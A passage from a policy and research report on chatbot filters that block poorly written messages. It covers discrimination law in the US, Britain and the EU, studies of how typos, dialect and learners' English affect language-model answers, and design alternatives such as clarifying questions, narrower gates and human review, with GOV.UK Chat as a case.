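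In 1979 a federal judge in Ann Arbor, Michigan, did give weight to a dialect, ruling for Black children whose school had not taken account of how they spoke at home when teaching them to read. But the statute he relied on requires schools to help pupils overcome language barriers, so it would not help someone blocked from using a chatbot.

### United States: disability

Disabled users have the strongest claims under American federal law. Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which covers businesses open to the public, prohibits "eligibility criteria that screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people, unless the business can show that the criteria are necessary for providing the service.

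A gate seems to fit this description if a customer has to pass it to get an answer. The words "tend to" mean that it can fit without blocking every disabled customer. The operator will struggle to argue that the gate is "necessary" if the chatbot can answer the blocked messages with the gate switched off.

The U.S. Code also prohibits a business from using "standards or criteria or methods of administration" that have the effect of discriminating on the basis of disability, whether directly or through a contract. An operator therefore can't defend a discriminatory gate by arguing that it is a technical filter rather than an eligibility criterion, or that a supplier provided it.

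The criterion doesn't have to be official either. The *Title III Technical Assistance Manual* gives the example of a restaurant with an unofficial policy of seating visibly disabled customers in its worst places. By the same reasoning, a default threshold that nobody at the company chose could still count as a criterion.

The Justice Department's commentary on the rule has a closer parallel. A shop that accepts only a driving licence as identification from customers paying by cheque may break the law, because some disabled people can't get a licence and another document would do. Well-formed sentences may likewise be a convenient sign that a message is genuine, but an operator usually has other ways to check.

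Security is the operator's most promising argument. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Eligibility criteria* allows a business to impose legitimate safety requirements that are necessary for safe operation and based on actual risks. The drafters probably had physical dangers in mind, so a court might not extend this to computer security. If it did, a perplexity filter with a measured detection rate would be much easier to defend than a gibberish scanner whose supplier doesn't publish one.

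### Public bodies and the delayed web rule

Title II of the ADA covers state and local government, and the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 covers federal agencies and organisations that receive federal money. Both impose a duty of effective communication, which requires the bodies they cover to communicate with disabled people as effectively as with others and to provide aids or services where needed. A chatbot that repeatedly rejects someone with aphasia may not meet that standard.

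In 2024 the Justice Department issued a more detailed rule for websites and apps, which requires state and local bodies to follow version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international technical standard. The department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) delayed the deadlines by a year, to 26 April 2027 for bodies serving 50,000 people or more and 26 April 2028 for smaller ones. The rule also covers content that a body provides through contractors, so it should apply to a bought-in chatbot.

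The guidelines contain little about chatbots, but one requirement could affect them considerably. If a site automatically detects an input error, it must identify the error and describe it to the user in text. The guidelines define an input error as information that the user provides and the site does not accept, which fairly describes a blocked message. A stock reply such as "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that" describes no error. The requirement is aimed mainly at forms, so this reading is open to argument. The related requirement to suggest a correction where one is known has a security exception, but the requirement to identify the error does not.

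A public body can argue that a change would fundamentally alter its service or impose an undue burden. Under the Department of Justice guidance accompanying the delay, the head of the body, or a delegate, must consider all the resources available and put the reasons in writing. Replacing a block with a message to staff would rarely cost enough to make this defence convincing.

The ADA's general duties remain in force during the delay, so disabled users already have rights before 2027. Individuals can sue under title II for a court order and their legal fees.

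### The dispute over private websites

Private businesses have no equivalent web rule. The Justice Department began work in 2010 on one rule for both public bodies and businesses, split it into two in 2015, withdrew both proposals in 2017 and later resumed work only on the public-sector rule. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) says the latest delay may indicate what a future rule for businesses might look like.

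Courts disagree about whether title III covers websites, because the businesses it lists are mainly physical places such as shops and restaurants. An appeals court in New England held in 1994 that a covered business does not need physical premises. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the western states allowed a blind customer to sue Domino's Pizza over its website and app, because they connected customers to its restaurants. The appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama ruled in 2021 that the website of Winn-Dixie, a supermarket chain, was not itself a covered place, but it later withdrew the decision.

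A chain with physical shops therefore faces more legal risk than a company that sells only online, and the ADA could apply to a chatbot in Boston but not to the same chatbot in Miami.

### United States: race and national origin

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. For a time it looked like a strong basis for complaints about language. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled against San Francisco's schools without requiring proof that they meant to harm anyone. The schools had taught about 1,800 Chinese-speaking pupils in English without help.

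In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a Spanish speaker challenged Alabama's policy of offering its driving test only in English, arguing that the policy had a discriminatory effect. The Supreme Court held that Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits only intentional discrimination. Federal agencies had issued regulations that also covered unintended effects. The Court assumed without deciding that these regulations were valid, but held that only the agencies, not private individuals, could enforce them.

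Several agencies have now repealed those regulations. An executive order of April 2025 directed the government to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the Department of Justice (2025) removed this liability from its Title VI rules on 10 December. The Labor Department's change took effect on 2 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026). HHS, the federal health department, followed on 23 July. HHS funds many of the state agencies that run health and welfare programmes, so its change matters for benefits.

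The Education Department announced its own repeal the same day. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department did not allow public comment first and that 60 civil rights and education organisations condemned the decision. Lawyers expect a court challenge, and Mitropoulos and Hildonen point out in *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026) that the lack of consultation makes one more likely.

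The loss may be smaller in practice than in law. The Department of Justice describes its enforcement of these regulations since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic". It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews from 2020 to 2024, and it did not record how many concerned unintended effects. But a complaint to an agency was the only way to use the regulations, and a complaint to these departments from a user whom a gate blocked by accident no longer has any prospect of success.

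An audit can still be evidence, because both the Justice Department and HHS say they will consider statistical disparities when deciding whether discrimination was intentional. But intent is hard to prove. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court said that discrimination is intentional only if a government chose a policy because of its harmful effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. An office that keeps a gate after learning that it blocks AAE speakers twice as often has acted in spite of the effect, so a claimant would need more evidence, such as emails showing that managers wanted fewer messages from those users.

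A shop that receives no federal money falls outside Title VI. Its customers could sue under section 1981, an older federal law against race discrimination in contracts, but they would also have to prove intent. Housing may be an exception, because the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. An agency can't undo that ruling, because it interprets a statute. It is uncertain whether the Act covers a chatbot that answers questions about rent support.

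### English as the official language

A March 2025 executive order made English the official language of the United States and revoked a Clinton-era order on helping people with limited English to use federal programmes. The Department of Justice's memo *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025) encourages all federal agencies to consider offering services only in English where the law allows.

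The memo relies on cases in which judges refused to treat language as equivalent to national origin. The closest to a benefits chatbot is *Soberal-Perez v. Heckler* (1983), in which a federal appeals court ruled that it was constitutional to give applicants for disability benefits forms and instructions only in English. The memo accepts that language can be a cover for discrimination by national origin, but says courts should infer this only if nothing else could explain the policy.

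That test is stricter than the one in the case it comes from, *Village of Arlington Heights* (1977). There, the Supreme Court mentioned patterns that only race could explain, but it called them rare and listed other kinds of evidence that courts should consider, including the history of a decision and any departure from normal procedure. If an agency skipped its usual testing to install a gate quickly, that could be used as evidence against it.

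The official-language policy also gives limited support to a language-quality gate, because the tenant who writes "My housing benefit payment not arrive" is writing in English. The memo encourages agencies to consider using AI and machine translation to communicate with people who have limited English, which suggests that their messages are still welcome. Under its first footnote, agencies must still communicate effectively with disabled people.

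The policy is still developing. Political Wire's *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only* (2026) quotes guidance of 12 November 2026 telling agencies to "strive to operate solely in English". The public can comment on it until 11 January, according to *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language* (Williams, 2026). *Trump Administration's Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025), from the immigrants' rights group NILC, argued that the earlier guidance could not cancel civil rights law. That is true of the statutes, but since *Sandoval* the main federal statute has offered little protection against unintentional discrimination.

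### State law

Mitropoulos and Hildonen note that state civil rights laws remain in force. Some go further than federal law. A 2003 Illinois statute prohibits state and local government from using methods that have a discriminatory effect by race, colour or national origin, and lets individuals sue. It restores much of what *Sandoval* removed. New Jersey adopted rules on disparate impact in December 2025, while the federal government was moving in the opposite direction.

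California has two relevant laws. One covers programmes that the state runs or funds, and its regulations prohibit methods with a discriminatory effect. The other, the Unruh Civil Rights Act, covers businesses and protects characteristics including "primary language". It offers second-language writers limited help, because claims generally require intent and the Act does not oblige businesses to offer services in other languages. A disabled customer is better placed, because any breach of the ADA also breaches the Unruh Act, so wrongly blocking a single message could cost a business at least $4,000 in damages.

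### Great Britain

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, still allows claims based on a rule's effect. A rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the operator can't show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Race includes nationality and ethnic or national origins, so a second-language writer has a clearer basis for a claim than under American federal law. Saving money is not a legitimate aim by itself, so an operator can't justify a gate whose only purpose is to reduce the bill for the language model.

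A claimant doesn't have to explain why the gate blocks their group more often. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants had passed a promotion test at lower rates than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the difference in results was enough to show that the group was disadvantaged. This helps people challenging a classifier, because even its developer may not know which features of a dialect raise the score. However, the operator can defend an individual claim by showing that something else caused the result, for example that the gate blocked a Polish speaker's message because it contained a long web address.

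Disabled people have two further claims. A service provider must make reasonable adjustments if its practices put disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, and "substantial" means only more than minor or trivial. The duty is anticipatory, so the provider should consider people with dyslexia or aphasia before any of them complains. The Act also prohibits unfavourable treatment because of something that arises from a disability, such as misspellings, unless the provider can justify it. This second claim fails if the provider did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the person was disabled. An anonymous chatbot user may have given no sign of a disability, so the adjustments claim is safer for them.

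Public bodies must also have "due regard" to equality when they make decisions. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty in using live facial recognition. The force had never tried to find out for itself whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the supplier had kept details of the training data confidential. The court did not need to find that the software was biased. A council that installs a gate relying on a supplier's accuracy figure is in much the same position.

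### The European Union

The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits indirect discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in areas that include social security, housing and the sale of goods and services. To justify its rule, the operator has to show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

*CHEZ*, a 2015 case from Bulgaria, shows how demanding the test for justification can be. To prevent tampering, an electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, while customers elsewhere had theirs at eye level. The EU's Court of Justice accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim. But it told the Bulgarian court to consider whether other measures would have worked and whether the policy was disproportionate, since it burdened and stigmatised a whole district because of what some residents had done. A gate that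 blocks many harmless learners to stop a few attackers raises the same questions.

The directive is harder for second-language writers to use, though, because it does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, and in *Jyske Finans* (2017) the court held that a person's country of birth does not establish their ethnic origin. That case concerned a Danish lender that asked a citizen born in Bosnia for extra identification. Evidence that a gate disadvantages a particular ethnic group will probably carry more weight than evidence about "non-native speakers" in general.

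EU disability discrimination law mainly covers employment, so disabled users of services rely on national law and on accessibility rules. The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to online shopping, consumer banking and several other services. It requires websites that disabled people can understand and operate, but exempts service businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. A separate directive covers the websites of public bodies.

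The EU's AI Act imposes no general duty on chatbots to accept every message. It does require providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and to give that information in an accessible form. Stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. Those systems must meet accessibility requirements, and their developers must check the data for bias.

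A chatbot that only explains the rules on housing benefit probably falls outside this category, but one that takes applications and helps assess them may not. It would then be hard to treat a gate in front of that chatbot as a separate product. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so an operator needs to check when they start to apply.

### Which laws reach the two services

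The table shows the main laws for two invented services, a public body's benefits chatbot and a shop's online assistant.

| | Benefits chatbot | Shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| US, disability | ADA title II, or the Rehabilitation Act | ADA title III, if the court applies it to the website |
| US, race and national origin | Title VI, for intentional discrimination only | Section 1981, for intentional race discrimination only |
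| US states | Effect-based laws in some states, such as Illinois | State laws on businesses, such as California's |
| Great Britain | Equality Act, including the public sector duty | Equality Act |
| European Union | Race Equality Directive, public-sector web rules, possibly high-risk duties under the AI Act | Race Equality Directive and, unless the shop is very small, the European Accessibility Act |

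### The benefits chatbot

Suppose a British council uses a gibberish scanner to screen messages to its housing benefit chatbot. An audit finds that the scanner blocks 2% of all messages, 15% of those from people with dyslexia and 60% of those from people with aphasia. Blocked users see an error notice and can visit an office that opens three days a week.

A claimant with aphasia would have a strong case for a reasonable adjustment. The disadvantage is far more than trivial, especially if a missed deadline costs someone a month's rent, and the council could remove it by changing one setting. The council would also have no detection rate to justify the scanner. If it switched the scanner on without considering disabled users, it has probably also breached the public sector duty. A state agency in the United States would face similar arguments under title II of the ADA. A second-language writer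 there, however, would need a helpful state law or evidence of intent to discriminate.

The council would have its best defence if it replaced its gate with a filter that targets only machine-generated strings, such as NVIDIA's rule for openings and closings. It would need its own figures showing that the filter rarely blocks disabled users and second-language writers, and that it catches attacks other guardrails miss. Anyone blocked should be able to reach a member of staff the same day, and any deadline should count from their first attempt. If the council had also written an equality assessment before the launch, it could argue that it had taken a real risk seriously and kept the burden on legitimate users very small.

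### The shop's assistant

A shop that sells kitchen equipment uses the same scanner, but it shows blocked customers a phone number that staff answer within three minutes. Its best defence is that the assistant is a convenience and everyone can get the same help by phone. A customer with dyslexia who wants to return a kettle loses very little. The stakes are also lower than for rent, and in parts of the United States the shop could add that the ADA doesn't apply to its website.

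This defence is strong for second-language writers who speak English comfortably, but weak for several of the disabled groups whom the gate is most likely to block. A deaf customer may be unable to use an ordinary phone line, and someone with aphasia, a severe stutter or slurred speech may find a call harder than typing. To rely on its staff as a defence, the shop should also let customers reach them by email or text chat that bypasses the gate.

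## Choosing between rejecting, asking, rewriting and letting through

Both services could avoid most of these legal problems by not rejecting the messages. Whether that is wise depends on what the gate achieves and how well the chatbot handles badly written messages.

### The case for a gate

Gates are cheap to run and usually fast. Scoring a message with a small classifier can cost far less than answering it with a large language model. The better perplexity filters also catch nearly all the machine-generated strings they target and block few legitimate users.

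A gate adds protection because it works separately from the chatbot. An attacker who finds a string that defeats the chatbot's safety training must also make that string look normal to the gate.

Rejecting a message can also be in the user's own interest. A chatbot that misreads a claimant's message may confidently answer a different question. If the claimant then misses a deadline, an error notice would have done less harm, because the claimant would have known to ask someone else.

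### The case against a gate

If a chatbot can't understand a learner's question, the organisation has chosen an inadequate chatbot, and the gate makes the learner bear the consequences. The gate also prevents staff from seeing how the chatbot would have answered the blocked messages, so they can't tell whether it would have understood them.

The gate blocks people for how they write, which depends far more on their first language, dialect or disability than on what they intend. An attacker can have a language model rewrite a harmful request in fluent English within seconds. Someone learning English could do the same with a question about rent, but only after realising that the wording was the problem.

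The two sides disagree mainly about whether the answers to sentences that people write themselves are bad enough to withhold. Neither has much reason to defend letting random strings through.

### How typos affect the answers

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on questions in 12 languages with realistic typing errors added. One typo for every ten words lowered average scores by 3.7% to 9.9%, depending on the model's family and size. In two of the three families, the largest models lost less than half as much as the smallest.

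Typos affected scores less in English than in most other languages. At the same typo rate, the Qwen models' average score in English fell from 62.3 to 58.8, while the Gemma models' score rose slightly, from 56.4 to 57.5. In Bengali, the Qwen models' average fell from 38.3 to 31.6. Scores fell more on mathematical problems than on simpler tasks, even though the researchers kept typos out of the numbers. A claimant who mistypes an amount or a date could cause a worse error.

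The largest model in that study had only 13 billion parameters, so a current commercial model may do better. But size alone may not solve the problem. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that errors in the letters that make up Korean syllables still lowered accuracy in larger models.

The type of error matters too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) reports that replacing words with others that sound the same lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, from 60.9% without typos. Speech recognisers often make this kind of mistake, so the result is mildly encouraging for people who dictate.

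*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) makes the more pessimistic prediction that AI will do much worse on legal questions from people without a lawyer's help than on the tidy questions in standard tests. It cites 2023 research in which small errors cut performance by roughly 20% to 33%. The models in that research are now old, and the prediction still needs testing on real legal questions.

### How dialect affects the answers

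Studies agree that dialect tends to lower LLMs' accuracy but disagree about how much. Pan, Choi and colleagues (*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, 2025) used fixed grammar rules to convert questions into six varieties of English. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, 2025) had a language model convert questions into African American English (AAE). This table shows the percentage of correct answers, with GPT-4o-mini results from the first study and GPT-4 results from the second.

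| Model and questions | Standard English | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, yes-or-no questions from web searches | 87.7 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science exams | 97.7 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, exams in 57 subjects | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4, science and technology | 82.1 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4, social science | 85.3 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4, humanities | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4, logic | 63.8 | 62.0 |

The conversion method may explain much of the disagreement. AAE speakers rated the language model's AAE as realistic, but converting the questions back showed 93.7% equivalence in meaning. Some questions may therefore have changed, and even a small change can alter the right answer to an exam question. But Pan and colleagues warn that rule-based conversion may understate the effect of real AAE.

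Pan and colleagues also report drops of up to about 20 points, but they count only questions a model had answered correctly in Standard English and leave out those it got right only in dialect. The smallest model, Gemma 2B, scored 34.1% on the 57-subject exams in both Standard English and Singapore English, yet it lost 21.6 points by this measure. Much of that apparent loss probably comes from a weak model guessing differently each time.

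### How learners' English affects the answers

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) is the largest recent test of how language models respond to learners' English. A language model translated requests that people had typed to chatbots in Chinese into English at different levels of skill in five areas: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). Another model graded the answers that 34 openly available models gave to 5,000 of these translations.

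Raising a request by one level on a four-level scale improved the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, depending on the skill. Going from the lowest to the highest level of one skill would therefore add 0.12 to 0.42 points. Using a model ten times as large added about 0.21 points, so an organisation could make up much of the difference by paying for a better model.

The results give little support for a grammar gate. Content and mechanics mattered most, and a gibberish classifier doesn't measure content, which here means how relevant and well developed the request is. Among requests with similar meanings, better spelling and punctuation still helped, but better grammar went with slightly worse answers.

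The study covered writing tasks such as drafting and editing but left out the shortest requests. Its automatic grades agreed only moderately with people's grades. The study is reasonable evidence that learners get somewhat worse answers, but it is not a good guide to one-line questions about benefits.

### When no answer is better than a doubtful one

Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 to the user, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer does harm of c. If the chatbot is correct with probability p, answering is worthwhile on average when:

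c < p / (1 − p)

The GPT-4 social science scores have the largest gap in the table, so they are the most favourable to a gate:

- For AAE, 0.711 / 0.289 is about 2.5.
- For Standard English, 0.853 / 0.147 is about 5.8.

The chatbot should answer both groups if a wrong answer does less than 2.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and neither group if it does more than 5.8 times as much. Blocking AAE speakers alone would help them on average only if the harm fell between those figures, and even then a clarifying question or a member of staff would probably help them more.

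### Let the model read the message

The simplest option is to switch off the gate and keep the content filter. This makes sense whenever a staff member would understand the message, because the studies above found that models usually answer such messages about as well as more cleanly written ones, or moderately worse.

Letting a message through fails when the chatbot misreads it and the user doesn't notice. The chatbot can begin its answer by restating the question, for example "You're asking why your payments keep arriving late," so that the user can correct any misreading.

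The remaining content filter may have its own dialect bias. Kim and colleagues tested whether retraining could reduce such a bias. The image-prompt filter NSFW-T had the largest dialect bias in their audit. They trained a small language model of the same type on different mixtures of Standard English and five dialects, keeping the total number of training prompts the same.

The researchers compared ordinary training with two alternatives. In balanced sampling, the model trains on each dialect's harmful and harmless prompts equally often, even if this means repeating the few dialect examples available. The other adds a loss function that focuses training on whichever group the model currently handles worst. The table shows averages over ten training runs. The last column is the average difference between a dialect's false positive rate and that of Standard English.

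| Standard English share of training data | Method | Accuracy for the worst-served group | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 68.17% | 11.47 points |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 84.58% | 5.24 points |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling | 90.79% | 3.00 points |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling and special loss | 91.50% | 2.93 points |
| 99.0% | Ordinary | 99.54% | 0.12 points |
| One sixth | Ordinary | 99.95% | 0.00 points |

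With 0.5% dialect data, the gap shrank by 2.31 points. Balanced sampling accounted for 2.24 of those points, and the special loss function added almost nothing. But the gap varied so much between runs, with standard deviations of 5.56 to 6.80 points, that the whole reduction could be due to chance.

The effect of adding dialect data is clearer. Increasing its share from 0.5% to 1% nearly closed the gap with ordinary training. Judging by the size of the dataset, that meant going from about 20 dialect prompts to 40.

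Real dialect would probably be harder for the filter. The same language model wrote the dialect prompts for training and testing, so the filter may have learned that model's version of each dialect. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, which may have made them easy to tell apart. Still, an operator should ask its supplier whether the training data includes dialect. Developers of gibberish classifiers could also add sentences from learners and dialect speakers to their "clean" examples, though Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

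### Ask a clarifying question

When a message gets a low language score, the chatbot can ask a question instead of blocking it. It might reply, "Do you mean that your housing benefit is late?" and offer "yes" and "no" buttons. This is better than asking users to rephrase their message, which some can't do.

alphagov's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, a design note from the team behind the British government's chatbot, recommends working out what the user needs before answering. The team studied 200 real questions and answers and found at least eight ways in which this could help, including clarifying questions.

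A chatbot can still ask for clarification too often or too rarely. If it asks about 30% of learners' messages and 5% of other people's, learners can get answers but have to work harder for them, so an audit should count the extra turns. Limiting the chatbot to one or two questions before it gives its best answer or offers staff help would stop it from asking indefinitely.

A message in perfect English can leave out an essential fact, and a language score won't detect the omission. The chatbot should therefore ask a question when it lacks information it needs, however well or badly the message is written.

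### Rewrite the message before filtering it

Some systems correct a message before passing it on. *POaaS* (2026) describes one that makes as few edits as possible to improve the answers of small models. It includes a simple typo score that adds 0.04 for each spelling error, up to 0.32, plus 0.05 for a question without a question mark and 0.05 for a message entirely in capitals or lower case. "who do i ask about my late housing benifit" would score 0.14 if the misspelling were on the system's list. In a repair system, a high score leads to help with the wording instead of a refusal.

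Correcting a misspelling such as "benifit" is fairly safe. Correcting grammar is riskier because a dialect's grammar may carry meaning, as the habitual "be" does in "My check be late". A language model making the corrections may also change more than the operator intended.

An experiment in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) makes this risk plausible. The researchers showed six models the beginning of an AAE tweet and asked which of two endings fitted better. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole test, Phi-4 chose the Standard English ending for 59.9% of AAE beginnings.

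Not every model had this preference. Gemma-3 chose the AAE ending 63.4% of the time in the main test, but 42.9% in a later test on a separate set of tweets. The experiment measured how models continue a text, not how they rewrite users' messages, so an operator would need to test its own rewriter.

Rewriting could also change a tone gate's verdict. The same six models labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and gave 13% to 48% of them a different label in Standard English than in AAE. These figures exclude tweets whose label also changed between two AAE versions, which reduces the effect of inconsistent labelling.

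The researchers cite evidence that Black users find such corrections hurtful, and they object that translating AAE before the model reads it erases the dialect. Translation may not solve the accuracy problem either. Pan and colleagues cite a study in which models still did significantly worse on dialect questions when prompted to translate them into Standard English first.

An operator that rewrites messages should give the model both versions, show the user the new wording and keep the original on file. If a tenant reports a threat from a neighbour, for example, staff need the tenant's exact words.

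### Narrow the gate to random strings

Operators using LLM Guard's gibberish scanner can remove "mild gibberish" from the labels that count as failures. A learner's sentence labelled mild gibberish would then pass. Removing "word salad" as well would protect people who type keywords or use communication aids, and would leave "noise" as the only failing label.

This is a large improvement for little work, but some real messages may still look like noise. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) includes a machine-made imitation of a Polish beginner spelling an instruction by ear: "Translejt de following lajn from English tu Chinese". Many readers would understand it, but a classifier may not recognise several of the words.

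The narrow gate also lets through attacks made of real words. If random strings are the only concern, the operator should compare the classifier with a high perplexity limit or a characters-per-token check, and keep whichever blocks the fewest real messages at an acceptable detection rate. Messages that fail can go to a stricter content filter or to staff, so even this gate doesn't have to reject anyone outright.

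### Check the output

A guardrail can check the chatbot's reply for harmful content, personal data or secret instructions. This is fairer to people who write in different ways because the guardrail scores the chatbot's writing instead of theirs. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens studied learners' English and found that models didn't copy users' spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers. The answers did reflect the requests' organisation and vocabulary, so an audit should still compare how often the guardrail blocks replies to each group.

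An output check adds cost and delay, because the model has to write an answer before the check can reject it, and the user may have to wait for both. The check also comes too late if the chatbot can take actions while preparing its reply, such as changing a claimant's address, so those actions need their own confirmation step.

### Offer a human route

A person can often understand a message that software cannot. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reports that the agencies behind the chatbot say it is not a replacement for helplines or for officers who speak to the public.

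The obstacle to having people review flagged messages is staff time. If a gate flags 5% of 100,000 messages a month and each takes three minutes to review, staff need 250 hours a month. If a narrower gate flags 0.5%, they need 25. An operator that doesn't have enough staff to review everything its gate flags should flag fewer messages rather than discard flagged messages unread.

Staff should receive the original message automatically so that the user doesn't have to write it again. The route to staff also fails if it is only a phone number, if the reply arrives after a deadline, or if nobody tells the user that the route exists.

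### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about its published guidance, combines several of these options. According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions in the first weeks after its soft launch on 26 March. They asked about two questions each on average, so one misunderstood message could be half of what someone asks the service.

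The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the chatbot's "question routing", in which a language model sorts messages by what the user wants and picks a suitable type of response. The categories include greetings, requests for advice and questions that GOV.UK can answer. Routing is partly meant to help users ask clearer questions. If GOV.UK has only some of the information, the chatbot gives a partial answer that points to the most relevant guidance.

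GOV.UK Chat uses a separate guardrail to block inappropriate messages. The developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, describes an input check for jailbreaks and an output check for content such as personal data or political rhetoric. Neither description mentions testing the user's grammar or fluency. This design separates unclear writing from misuse, unlike a language-quality gate.

The chatbot does reject some messages for their form. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the government's public record of the tool, says it refuses any message that appears to contain a phone number, email address or card number, and tells the user it has done so. Because it treats 16 digits in a row as a card number, it could wrongly refuse a message with a long reference number. But users can fix this by deleting the number, whatever their level of English.

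Routing doesn't guarantee a good answer. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes a case in which the chatbot left out a £100,000 income threshold and didn't ask for the information needed to apply it. Better models have also made the service slower. daily.dev's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve*, a summary of a news report, reports 90% accuracy after two pilots, up from 76%, and an average response time of 10.7 seconds, so every clarifying question adds a noticeable delay.

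DSIT's record, published in October 2025, covers a pilot with up to 2,000 users. It gives no routing or guardrail error rates for dialect speakers, second-language writers or disabled people. It lists completed data protection and security assessments but no equality assessment, though one may exist elsewhere.

The record has "N/A" in the entry for how complete and representative the data is, which is understandable for a collection of government web pages. But the team also tests the routing on sample questions, and the record has no information on who wrote them or whether any were in dialect or learners' English.

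The team could fill this gap by sending paired prompts through the router and the jailbreak check and publishing the results for each group. The public comments under the launch announcement contain examples of the kind of English to include, such as "I am getting trouble while linking my E-Visa to my UKVI Account."

People who can't get an answer can still search or browse GOV.UK, but someone who struggles to write a question may also struggle to choose search terms. The chatbot is available only in a smartphone app, and the Government Digital Service is still exploring how it can help people who need to contact a department directly.

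### A decision table

In this table, stakes are high if a user could lose money, housing, medical care or a legal right. Another channel counts as available only if the people the gate would block can use it in time. An operator facing several of these threats should treat each separately, because a gate that is reasonable against random strings is not reasonable against poor grammar.

| Threat | Stakes for the user | Another channel available? | Suggested choice |
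|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot may misread poor writing | Low | Yes or no | Let the message through and restate the question in the answer |
| The chatbot may misread poor writing | High | Yes | Ask one clarifying question, then offer staff help |
| The chatbot may misread poor writing | High | No | Ask, give a cautious partial answer with its source, and improve the chatbot or add a human route |
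| Machine-made attack strings | Low | Yes | Reject random strings only, explain why and link to the other channel |
| Machine-made attack strings | Low | No | Send suspicious messages to a stricter content filter and check the output |
| Machine-made attack strings | High | Yes | Hold suspicious messages for staff to review the same day |
| Machine-made attack strings | High | No | Don't reject on language alone; use a content filter and an output check |
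| Harmful requests in ordinary prose | Low or high | Yes or no | Use a content filter and an output check, since a language-quality gate won't help |
| Abuse that staff may read | Low or high | Yes or no | Hide the abuse behind a warning, answer the question and pass threats to a trained person |
| An unclear request to change a record | High | Yes or no | Make no change until the user has confirmed it, and offer staff help where possible |
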